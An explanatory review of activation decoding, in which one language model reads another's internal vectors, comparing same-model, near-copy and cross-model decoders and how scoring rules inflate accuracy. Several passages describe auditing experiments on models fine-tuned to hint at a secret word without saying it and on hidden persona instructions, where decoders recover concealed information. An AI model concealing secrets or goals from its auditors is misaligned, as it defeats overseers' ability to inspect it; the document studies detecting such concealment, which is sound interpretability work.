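# Measured accuracy of same-model versus cross-model activation decoding

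## What is being compared when one model reads another's activations?

Activation decoding methods describe a language model's internal state in words. A researcher runs one model, the subject, on some text and copies a vector of numbers that the model computed on the way to its output. The researcher then inserts the vector into a second model, the decoder, along with a question in plain English, and takes the decoder's answer as a description of what the vector contains.

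The methods belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. An older interpretability tool, the probe, is a small classifier that predicts one property, such as the sentiment of a review, from a model's internal numbers. A probe needs labelled examples and a fixed list of possible answers, whereas a decoder accepts any question that fits in a prompt. The decoder can be the subject itself, a retrained copy of it, or some other model. Researchers usually start from a copy, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that this usually works better than starting from a different model. A different model could still be useful, because a small decoder could read a large subject with little compute, and a strong one might describe a weak subject's states better than the subject can.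 The copy's advantage might come from the numbers meaning the same thing in both models, or from something more ordinary, such as training data.

### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers: they turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both steps add to the existing vector and leave the old content in the sum. Ignoring normalisation, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

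$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream, and an activation, from here on, is its value at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 entries. Single entries seldom mean anything readable. Meanings tend to lie along directions, that is, particular combinations of entries, and the space of a model's activations at a layer, with the meanings its directions carry, is the model's representation space there.

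An activation holds information about earlier tokens as well as its own, because attention keeps bringing it in. In an example from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), the vector at the last word of "Alexander the Great" decodes first to Great Britain, a few layers later to the Great Depression, and only then to the king.

### One decoding, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an activation identifies a country. The researcher gives the subject a sentence that mentions the United States and saves the activation at the token "States" from, say, layer 15. The decoder gets the unfinished phrase "The largest city in x", where "x" is a placeholder. At a chosen layer of the decoder, the researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved activation, then runs the remaining layers and collects the output. If the output includes "New York City", the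 decoding counts as a success.

The decoder never receives the original sentence, so anything it produces about that sentence has to come through the vector. The name of the city, however, may come from the decoder's own training, with the activation carrying no more than "United States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the injection can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the vector stored it.

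In the Patchscopes notation, $h_i^\ell$ is the activation that the subject $\mathcal{M}$ computes at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of a source prompt $S$. The receiving side has a target prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in it, a decoder $\mathcal{M}^*$, a layer $\ell^*$ of that decoder, and a mapping $f$ that may transform the vector on the way. The injection is then a single replacement:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell).$$

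In the example, $S$ is the sentence about the United States, $T$ is the phrase about the largest city, and $i^*$ is the position of "x". If the subject and decoder are the same model, $f$ can be the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged.

The term "target model" means the decoder in *Patchscopes* but the subject in much of the later literature.

### Four methods in this notation

Patchscopes is more a template with these slots to fill than a single method, and it doesn't train the decoder. Changing $T$ changes what the decoder produces. A few examples of "name: description" followed by the placeholder elicit a description, while a string of repeated words elicits the token itself. When $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^*$ differ, the researcher first has to fit a mapping.

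Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed much the same idea in *SelfIE*, where the subject model always decodes its own activations. Their standard prompt has five placeholders in a row, followed by the opening words of a reply, which introduce a summary of the message. They write the same activation into all five placeholders at layer 3 and let the model finish the reply.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) adds training by fine-tuning a decoder on activations paired with questions and correct answers, much as developers train image models on pictures paired with questions. For example, one training activation might come from a prompt asking for a reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, paired with a question about how the assistant will write. LatentQA injects the activations of a whole stretch of text, whereas Patchscopes usually injects the activation of one token.

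Activation oracles are LatentQA decoders with a broader education. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activations. They also add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, where the earlier methods replace it, and they rescale $v$ first:

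$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The rescaling lets one decoder accept vectors of very different magnitudes, but it also discards that information, so an oracle can use only the activation's direction.

### Three pairings, and two kinds of copy

Studies pair the decoder with the model whose activations it reads (the subject) in three ways. In same-model decoding, the decoder is either the unchanged subject or a copy of it trained to decode. In near-copy decoding, the decoder and subject started from the same or almost the same weights but were then trained differently. In cross-model decoding, the decoder was trained separately, and may be a different size of model from the same family (a developer's series of related models, such as Llama) or come from a different family.

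In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B as the subject and trained five decoders on the same task. One started from Llama-3.1-8B itself. Two started from near-copies, the older Llama-3-8B and the chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other two started from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and from Qwen3-8B, part of Alibaba's Qwen family.

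The phrase "a fine-tuned copy" can mean more than one thing, and the difference affects how to read the results. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses it in the usual sense, for an oracle that starts from the subject's weights and learns to decode through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The subject itself doesn't change, so every activation the decoder receives, in training or afterwards, comes from the same network. This is same-model decoding. Strictly speaking, the decoder is no longer the same model as the subject once training has changed its outputs. Belinda Li and colleagues concede this but keep the term "self-explaining".

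In other experiments, the subject changes. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, then used it to read activations from 20 altered versions of Gemma, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The subject and decoder had therefore been fine-tuned in different ways from the same original model, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any altered version. This kind of near-copy decoding is the case an auditor would care about, because an audit aims to find out what the extra training added.

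### Why a shared space could matter

Suppose two models have activations with only two entries. The subject represents Paris as $(1,0)$ and Rome as $(0,1)$. The second model, used as the decoder, learned the same facts but represents Paris as $(0,1)$ and Rome as $(-1,0)$. If the subject's vector for Rome, $(0,1)$, is injected into the second model without a mapping, the decoder will give a fluent but wrong answer about France, because that vector represents Paris in the second model. The subject's vector for Paris, $(1,0)$, won't be decoded correctly either, because it is the opposite of the second model's vector for Rome.

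Nothing is missing from the vectors. In both models the two cities lie at right angles, and a quarter turn carries one scheme into the other:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $f = R$, the decoder receives its own representation of Rome when the subject's activation represents Rome. A decoder that is a copy of the subject does not need this mapping.

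This kind of mismatch can occur in real transformers. Suppose an engineer rotates everything a model writes into the residual stream by a matrix $Q$, and multiplies every weight matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by the reverse rotation $Q^\top$. The reading matrices then compute $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$, so the activations are rotated but the model's output stays the same. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, relies on this result. Training starts from random weights, and by this argument nothing in it favors one orientation over another.

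The argument is slightly too simple, because individual coordinates sometimes do carry special weight in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines such cases and tentatively attributes them to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Still, experiments with separately trained networks look much like the toy case. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining a network on the same data produces vectors that are incompatible with the original ones but leaves the angles among them unchanged.

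McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the idea on nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small research model, with different random starts. The test used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, called SAE features, only a few of which are active at a time. An autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations less accurately than a constant guess would have. Applying one fitted rotation restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. However, the runs shared an architecture, and Pythia-70m has about a hundredth as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter models used in most decoding studies. Llama and Qwen differ in training data and design as well as in their random starts, and no theorem guarantees that a rotation will align them.

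Even when the subject and decoder share weights, representation spaces can differ between layers. Most of these methods take an activation from a middle layer of the subject and insert it into an early layer of the decoder. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this works because every layer adds to the same running sum, which may give the layers roughly one common format.

### Mappings, from a rotation to a network

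When two models' activations have different numbers of entries, vectors from one must be mapped to the size the other uses. Activation vectors have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger model cannot take the smaller model's vectors directly. The simplest mapping is a projection, a matrix with 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns.

Researchers can fit a mapping in two ways. One is to run both models on the same texts and choose the mapping that brings the subject's activations $h_s$ closest to the decoder's own activations $h^*_s$. For an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix $A$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, that means minimising

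$$\sum_s \|A h_s + b - h^*_s\|^2.$$

McCann's fit restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections and drops $b$. The other way is to train the mapping on the decoding task itself instead of fitting it to the decoder's activations. Belinda Li and colleagues tried the 70B model with a randomly initialized projection and with one first fitted to the decoder's activations.

Mappings also vary widely in size. A rotation of 4,096-entry vectors has about 8 million free parameters, and an affine map has about 17 million. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a system for reading many subject models with one decoder, uses a 241-million-parameter adapter to turn one activation into a series of artificial tokens. If a rotation is enough, the two spaces must have nearly the same geometry. Success with a large adapter is weaker evidence of that, because the adapter may do part of the interpretation itself.

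### How studies score the answers

The simplest measure is answer accuracy, the share of questions for which the expected answer appears in the output. This share depends on the counting rule. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generate up to 20 tokens for every possible injection layer and count a success if the answer appears for any layer, so a 32-layer decoder gets 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the combined score would be 81 percent. Real attempts at neighbouring layers resemble one another, so they inflate the score by less than this. LatentQA decoders get one attempt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods, each under its own usual counting rule.

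For SAE features, the decoder is usually asked what kind of input makes the feature active, and Belinda Li and colleagues grade its description with a simulator score. If the decoder describes a feature as "city names", another language model, the simulator, is given only that description and some text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity, usually multiplied by 100. The reference descriptions that the team trained on scored only 43.3, so a decoder that scores in the mid-forties is doing well. The team also had a language model judge how closely each description matched the reference, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. This judge agreed with human raters 81.25 percent of the time.

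Studies with longer answers often use measures of textual similarity, which don't check whether an answer is true. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that it covers into one score. If the reference is "the capital of France", the answer "the capital of Italy" scores 0.75 because it shares three of the four words, while "Paris" scores zero. BERTScore compares words by the vectors that another language model assigns to them, so it gives credit for synonyms. It can be negative when researchers rescale it so that unrelated sentences score near zero, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports several negative values.

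Scores from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, even when the task has the same name. On naming a country's currency, Patchscopes scored 51 percent in its original paper and 31 percent in tests by Millicent Li and colleagues. The first figure is for GPT-J, an older open model, on questions it could already answer from text, averaged over all its layers. The second is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the first 15 layers. Other choices also affect scores. Belinda Li's team ran SelfIE at five injection strengths and kept the best explanation, while Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and reported the better one. A difference between two decoders' scores is meaningful only when a single study tests both on the same questions and the same subject model's activations, with the same scoring rule.

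## How accurate is decoding when the decoder has had no training for it?

The easiest way to decode an activation is to feed it back into the model that produced it, without any training. Patchscopes and SelfIE both had good results with this method in 2024, and Patchscopes also used a larger model from the same family as the decoder. Later tests, on newer models and with stricter scoring or harder questions, have mostly found much lower accuracy. One reason is that the original scoring rule allowed decoders dozens of attempts at each answer.

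### Recovering the next token

The simplest thing to look for in an activation is the word that the subject model is about to produce. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations from passages of the Pile, a large collection of text, and measured how early in the layers the model's final prediction is available. Their target prompt repeats a few random tokens in a pattern such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; x". They inject the activation in place of the "x", at the same layer it came from, and the remaining layers run as usual. The pattern encourages the model to copy whatever is in that last position.

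The score is called precision@1. If $p$ is the subject's real output distribution for a passage and $\tilde{p}^{\,\ell}$ is the distribution decoded from layer $\ell$, a decoding counts as correct when both have the same most likely token:

$$\arg\max_t \tilde{p}^{\,\ell}_t = \arg\max_t p_t.$$

The answer key is therefore the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and not the word that came next in the passage.

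The team tested LLaMA2, Vicuna, GPT-J and Pythia models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on 2,000 passages, and compared the token-identity prompt with two older methods. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the last one and converts it directly into token probabilities. The tuned lens applies a fitted affine map to the activation first, then does the same. The token-identity prompt had the highest precision in all four models from layer 10 upward, with a gain of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. Every method did badly in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

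Part of this advantage comes from extra computation. Both lenses skip the layers between the activation and the output, while with the prompt, those layers process the vector further. A success at layer 18 therefore doesn't show that the prediction was already complete there.

### Recovering facts about an entity

In the attribute tests, the decoder has to produce a fact that the source text may never mention, such as a country's largest city from the activation at "States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-J with 1,453 examples covering 12 kinds of fact, and placed each entity in sentences from Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained a probe at each layer to pick the right answer from the same activation.

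Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than the probe on six of the 12 tasks and significantly less accurate on one, naming the category an object belongs to (54.8 against 65.6 percent). Some gaps were very large. Patchscopes correctly named a company's chief executive 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe, and the country a food comes from 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent.

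The probe was at a serious disadvantage, however, because it could only choose among answers that occurred in its training data. Companies rarely share a chief executive, so for a new company the right answer was usually not on its list. On national capitals, a task that the team left out of the main comparison, the probe scored zero. Half of the 12 tasks also had fewer than 40 examples to train and test on. Where the same few answers recur, as with an athlete's sport or playing position, the two methods did not differ significantly. The large gaps are good evidence that an open vocabulary helps, but much weaker evidence that Patchscopes extracts more information from the activation.

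Accuracy was also highest when both the source layer and the injection layer were in the early to middle part of the model. Late source layers did worse, probably because activations there increasingly represent the next token. Late injection leads to what Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. The earlier layers have already processed the original "x", and the tokens that follow can still attend to it there. When Vicuna-13B decoded its own activations for "Paris Hilton", its descriptions over the first six layers went from a type of pasta to the hotel chain to the socialite. From layer 7 onward, it described a placeholder for a variable, which was a fluent and accurate description of its own prompt.

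### What the any-layer rule adds

In the GPT-J tests, a decoding counted as correct if injection at any layer produced the right answer. A researcher decoding an unknown activation couldn't use this rule, because picking the right output from dozens requires already knowing the answer.

Millicent Li and colleagues repeated six of the tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using both the any-layer rule and a single injection from layer 15 into the decoder's first layer. The table shows their results beside the original ones, in percent.

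| Task | GPT-J, any injection layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, any injection layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one source and one injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 51 | 31 | 9 |
| Food's country of origin | 64 | 21 | 11 |
| Athlete's position | 72 | 41 | 11 |
| Athlete's sport | 46 | 73 | 22 |
| Product's maker | 63 | 32 | 14 |
| Star's constellation | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Average | 52 | 38 | 12 |

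Only part of the drop from 38 to 12 percent is due to the rule. The 38 percent is an average over source layers 1 to 15, and layer 15 alone may be a worse source than most of the others. The first layer may also be a poor place to inject. A pair of layers chosen in advance, on separate data, might score above 12 percent. Still, a user would score about one in ten with this particular setting, and another layer-15 result in the same paper averages just under 10 percent.

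The rule helps most where there are few plausible answers. Only a few professional sports are likely answers for an athlete, so 32 outputs have a good chance of including the right one by luck. This task shows the largest fall in the table. The GPT-J column also covers only questions that the model could answer from text, whereas Llama could answer 64 percent of its questions that way.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. They selected 46 questions for which the model could answer each step separately. They took the activation at the end of the phrase describing the company and injected it into the part of the question that asks for the chief executive. Accuracy was 50 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for the plain question and 35.7 percent when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. However,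 a question counted as correct if any combination of source layer and injection layer produced the right answer. Vicuna-13B has 40 layers, so this method had up to 1,600 attempts per question, while the other two had one each. The team presents the result as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to step-by-step prompting.

### A larger sibling as the decoder

In their original experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested cross-model decoding, using the larger model of a family to decode activations from the smaller one. They paired Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and Pythia-6.9B with Pythia-12B. They left the decoders unchanged but fitted affine maps between the layers of the two models in each pair.

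With the token-identity prompt, next-token prediction reached a precision of about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia at the best combination of layers. Precision was highest when the two layers were at matching depths, and injecting into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

The 0.8 shows that a simple map can carry usable information from one sibling to the other, but it doesn't separate what the smaller model had computed from what the larger one would have predicted anyway. The fit pushes the mapped vector toward the one the larger model would have computed from the same text. If the fit were perfect, the output would be the larger model's prediction, and it would match the smaller model's only as often as the two siblings agree. Models trained on the same text probably agree on most easy tokens.

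The other test asked for descriptions of people, places and things. The prompt listed three examples, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ended with the placeholder. The team took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and injected activations from the first ten layers. They scored each description by its ROUGE-L overlap with Wikipedia's short description. Vicuna-13B generally produced better descriptions from Vicuna-7B's activations than Vicuna-7B did, for both popular and rare entities.

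Pythia showed no such gain, because the larger model was worse than the smaller one even at describing its own activations. In both families, the cross-model result tracked the decoder's own skill at the task. This fits the scoring method, which uses Wikipedia as the reference, so a decoder that knows more about an entity or writes more like an encyclopedia will score higher from the same vector. In the Vicuna result, another model did outperform the subject model on the subject's own activations, but most likely because it was a stronger decoder.

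These experiments support cross-model decoding only within a family. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, a general design and most of their training text, and differ mainly in size. Fitting an affine map also requires pairing the two models' activations token by token, which is awkward when the models split text differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left other families to future work. When Millicent Li and colleagues later injected Llama activations into Mistral's Ministral, accuracy was low on all six tasks.

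### SelfIE on a choice between two answers

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games. Each sample described a series of actions and the states of various objects, and came with one true and one false state for one of the objects, such as open and closed. They took Llama-2-70B-Chat's activation at the object's last mention, injected it back into the same model, and told the model to choose between the two states.

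Across 3,400 samples, accuracy was between 60 and 80 percent, depending on the source layer, and was higher for later source layers. Guessing between the two options would give 50 percent, so the lower end of the range is a weak result. A linear probe needed about 100 labelled examples to match this accuracy. Injecting before layer 20 generally worked better than injecting later, perhaps because a vector inserted late passes through too few layers to influence the answer.

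In the same test, Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each decoding its own activations, were less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion model chose neither option in 27 percent of its answers, compared with 18 percent for the 13-billion model and 4 percent for the 70-billion model. When they did choose an option, all three were about equally accurate. The largest model was better at following the instruction, but there was no sign that it could extract more from the vector.

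Open-ended descriptions are harder to check, because a language model tends to keep writing. If an activation decodes to "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only the first two words came from the vector. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word $t_i$ of a description by how much the injected activation $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words before it:

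$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

A high score means that the word depends on the activation, but the word may still describe the activation incorrectly, because a vector can change the output even when the decoder misreads it.

A stronger check is to act on a description and see whether the model changes accordingly. Chen and colleagues instructed Llama to value humans above aliens, and it favored humans in all 100 test dilemmas. They then found an activation that SelfIE described in terms of equality, and retrained one layer to produce it. Afterwards the model treated the two species equally in 96 of the dilemmas. With randomly chosen activations, it did so only 1 percent of the time. The activation had roughly the effect its description suggested, although this was a single case that the team picked by hand.

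### The strength of the injected vector

The SelfIE paper copies activations without adjusting their length. Length turned out to matter a great deal when researchers applied the method to SAE features, which are directions with no natural length. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) injected Gemma 2B features into the same model in place of the word "X" and asked what "X" meant. The model gave a range of contradictory explanations when the vector was too short and generic ones when it was too long, for example that the word refers to something specific.

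Decoding probably fails at low strength because every layer adds to the residual stream, so a very short vector soon becomes a small part of the total. *Superscopes* (2025) amplifies vectors before injecting them, and reports that Patchscopes and similar methods rarely succeed on the output of a single MLP, which is only one of many additions to the stream.

The right strength differs from feature to feature, and the generated text doesn't show when the strength is wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated explanations at 32 strengths per feature and developed measures for choosing among them automatically. Their explanations agreed with existing labels for only 51 to 54 percent of features, but those labels were also weak because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few examples. In a strict manual check of 100 disagreements, the model's own explanation alone was right in 20 cases and the existing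 label alone in 21. Later studies, including one by Belinda Li and colleagues that adapted the prompt, used this version of SelfIE as a baseline for trained decoders.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give an example, which they say they cherry-picked, of a feature in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that responds to code for handling events such as mouse clicks. With no training in decoding, the model described the feature at strength 1 as a small hill or mound of earth, at strength 2 as a device that detects and reports an event, and at strength 3 as a formal meeting.

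Untrained decoding did better on SAE features overall than this example suggests. Pepper and colleagues had a model write short texts to match each description and counted how often those texts activated the feature. With a choice of six strengths, untrained SelfIE scored 48.1 percent on the 70B model, almost the same as the existing labels' 50.0 percent. It did clearly worse than the labels on a separate test of whether the descriptions could be used to identify text that activates the feature.

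### Harder tests since 2024

Whole documents have proved much harder to recover. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, averaged the activations of a scientific abstract at layer 15 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and injected the result into eight positions of a prompt for the same model. The output resembled the right abstract more closely than any of 99 others from the same subfield 6.0 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing, and a fifth of the outputs collapsed into repetition. Their own trained method, which turns a document into a small set of weight changes, reached 91.8 percent. This is a severe test of untrained decoding, because averaging over a whole document probably loses a good deal of information and neither Patchscopes nor SelfIE was designed for it.

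Pepper and colleagues used decoding to look for unspoken steps in reasoning. For example, given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They decoded activations from 500 such prompts at every layer and at up to 20 token positions, ten times each, for up to 6,400 outputs per prompt. Untrained SelfIE named the missing person or thing at least once for 56.4 percent of prompts. But among prompts where both the untrained method and a trained variant succeeded, only 0.38 percent of the untrained outputs contained the name. Many of the other outputs could not have contained it, because they came from tokens before the model could have worked out the answer. Even so, a user who didn't already know to look for Plato would be unlikely to pick him out.

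The same team's test on encyclopedia topics produced the lowest scores. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with "Tell me about" followed by one of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, took the activation at layer 19 and subtracted the average over all topics. They then inserted the resulting vector at the model's input layer, had the model describe it, and used a text-matching program to find the topic closest to the description. Untrained SelfIE led to the right topic 1.3 percent of the time at the best of six strengths for the inserted vector. Increasing model size did not fix this. In Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, tested at a single fixed strength, the right topic was among the 100 closest matches in under 2 percent of cases.

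Pepper and colleagues then trained a mapping and left the model itself unchanged. An affine map with 16.8 million parameters raised accuracy on the Llama test from 1.3 to 93.7 percent. A much simpler map, which multiplies every vector by one number $\alpha$ and adds one fixed vector $b$,

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

reached 79.4 percent with only 4,097 parameters. Some of the improvement may be a matter of format, since $b$ by itself makes the model write generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. But $b$ is the same for every topic, so it can't identify any of them. That information was in the activations all along, and the unchanged model could use it once the vectors arrived in a suitable form. Subject and decoder had identical weights throughout, which was not enough to make a vector from layer 19 readable at the input layer.

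## How accurate are decoders trained from a copy of the subject?

Pepper and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and trained only a mapping in front of it. LatentQA and activation oracles train the decoder itself, which starts as a copy of the subject and learns to answer questions about the vectors it receives. Both are far more accurate than the untrained copy. Oracles can also find some secrets in subjects that were fine-tuned separately. But an oracle trained on one of these fine-tuned subjects can be worse at finding that subject's secret than an oracle trained on the original model.

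### How LatentQA makes its training examples

Nobody can write down the correct description of an activation just by looking at it, so Pan and colleagues build examples in which they know roughly what the activation should contain. Each example begins with an instruction, called the control, such as "Imagine you are a pirate". An ordinary request, called the stimulus, follows, such as a question about the color of the sky. Without the control, the model would answer most requests in its default style, leaving little to describe. A separate language model then writes questions and answers about how the subject behaves. One question might ask how the assistant will speak, with the answer "Like a pirate".

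OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the controls, expanded them into dialogues and produced the questions. Some questions are about the control itself, and others are about what follows from it. The dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 8,703 are about information supplied in the prompt, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

In early experiments, decoders trained on a simpler version of this data often failed to generalize. Pan and colleagues suggest that the decoders may have used a shortcut, since a decoder given the activations at the control's own tokens can recover the words of the instruction directly. In part of the data, they therefore supply only the activations at the stimulus. Attention has already carried some information about the control into those later activations, so the decoder can still answer the question, but not by recovering the word at each position. Other examples use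 the control alone, or the stimulus together with the reply.

The decoder in the main tests is a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of the subject, insert them at layer 0 of the copy, and train the copy with LoRA to give the correct answer $a$ to the question $q$. This means minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid [\mathrm{Act}], q, a_{<t}),$$

where $[\mathrm{Act}]$ stands for the injected activations and $\theta$ for the decoder's trainable weights.

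After a sweep over layers, Pan and colleagues chose to read activations from layer 15 and insert them at layer 0. Activations from the middle of a model are very different from those its first layer normally handles, and they attribute the brittleness of Patchscopes and SelfIE to this mismatch. Their own decoder has thousands of chances to adapt to it during training. Barez and colleagues explain LatentQA's advantage the same way, but they list how well the decoder's learning generalizes as one of the method's unsolved problems.

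### LatentQA against untrained decoding

Pan and colleagues tested their decoder on six of the attribute tasks from Patchscopes, none of which appeared in its training data. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the two decoders, accuracy is averaged over activations from the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Linear probe | Patchscopes (untrained copy) | LatentQA (trained copy) |
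|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Product's maker | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
| Average | 38.2 | 32.2 | 70.4 |

The comparison with Patchscopes is the most informative because both decoders start from the same weights and read the same subject. Training raised average accuracy by 38 points. Some of that gain may come from being better at answering questions rather than at reading activations, since the trained copy was trained to answer questions about activations and the untrained copy was prompted to complete a sentence.

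The lead over probes is less informative. Pan and colleagues took the probe figures from the Patchscopes paper, which reports them for GPT-J, so the comparison changes the subject model as well as the decoding method. The probes were also at a disadvantage because they had to choose from a closed list of answers.

In another test, closer to an audit, the subject had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 famous people or fictional characters. The decoder received only the activations at the user's messages and had to identify the assistant's persona. GPT-4 then matched its answer to the list. In a harder version, all 25 were scientists and the question was about the assistant's most famous discovery. The trained decoder identified 100 percent of the personas in the easy version and 92 percent in the hard one. It beat SelfIE by 76 and 77 percentage points, although both methods used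 the subject's own weights.

The decoder also beat GPT-4, which had to guess the persona from the visible conversation, by 2.7 points in the easy version and 18.7 in the hard one. GPT-4 never saw the hidden instruction, which was in the subject's context when it computed the activations. The result is good evidence that activations at the user's words contain information about an earlier instruction that the conversation doesn't reveal.

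Accuracy rose sharply with model size. With a subject and decoder of 1 billion parameters each, accuracy was 30 percent on the easy personas and 12 percent on the hard ones. At 3 billion each, it was 96 and 88 percent. The decoder was always a copy of the subject, so both grew together, and the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from richer activations in the subject and how much from a more capable decoder.

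Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may hallucinate, because there is no answer key for activations in general. As indirect evidence that it reads activations correctly, they used it to change the subject's behavior. They calculated how to change the activations so that the decoder would be more likely to answer "unbiased", and fine-tuned the subject in that direction. The share of sentence pairs in which the subject assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability fell from 64.3 to 60.9 percent, a small but statistically significant drop.

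### Attempts to reproduce LatentQA

Mansuri and colleagues planned to use LatentQA as a trained baseline in their experiments on scientific abstracts, but reported in September 2026 that they could not reproduce it from its released code and checkpoint. They published no scores for it because a broken baseline would look exactly like the result they hoped for. The failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the released files than with the method, because other teams have successfully trained their own versions.

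*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a LatentQA decoder and an activation oracle on the same data, about 166,000 short texts of six kinds, and compared them with the two untrained methods. Each decoder received one vector, the activation at the last token of a text of up to 64 tokens. It answered one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. The table gives the average score out of 100 when each subject decodes its own activations, at the layer that scored best on separate validation data.

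| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| SelfIE | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| Activation oracle | 42.3 | 49.6 |
| LatentQA | 47.5 | 51.6 |

The untrained decoders answered at least 97 percent of the questions, so their low scores reflect wrong answers, not refusals. The trained decoders had been trained on the same kinds of text and question as the test, which probably widened the gap. Even so, they answered roughly half the questions correctly from one vector, far better than any untrained method did on whole passages.

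LatentQA also did slightly better than the oracle here. The two methods normally differ most in their training data, but Zhao and colleagues removed that difference. The rest of the oracle's design gave it no advantage, which suggests that oracles gain mainly from the wider range of examples they usually train on.

### The activation oracle recipe

Karvonen and colleagues combined three sources of training data. About 64,000 examples come from the LatentQA dataset. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations. This task needs no labelling because the answers are already in the text, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

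A decoder given activations for a whole passage could solve many of the classification tasks by reconstructing the passage and answering from the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore supply a single activation in two-thirds of the classification examples. They take it from a random position one to five tokens before the end, because always using the same position made their decoder brittle.

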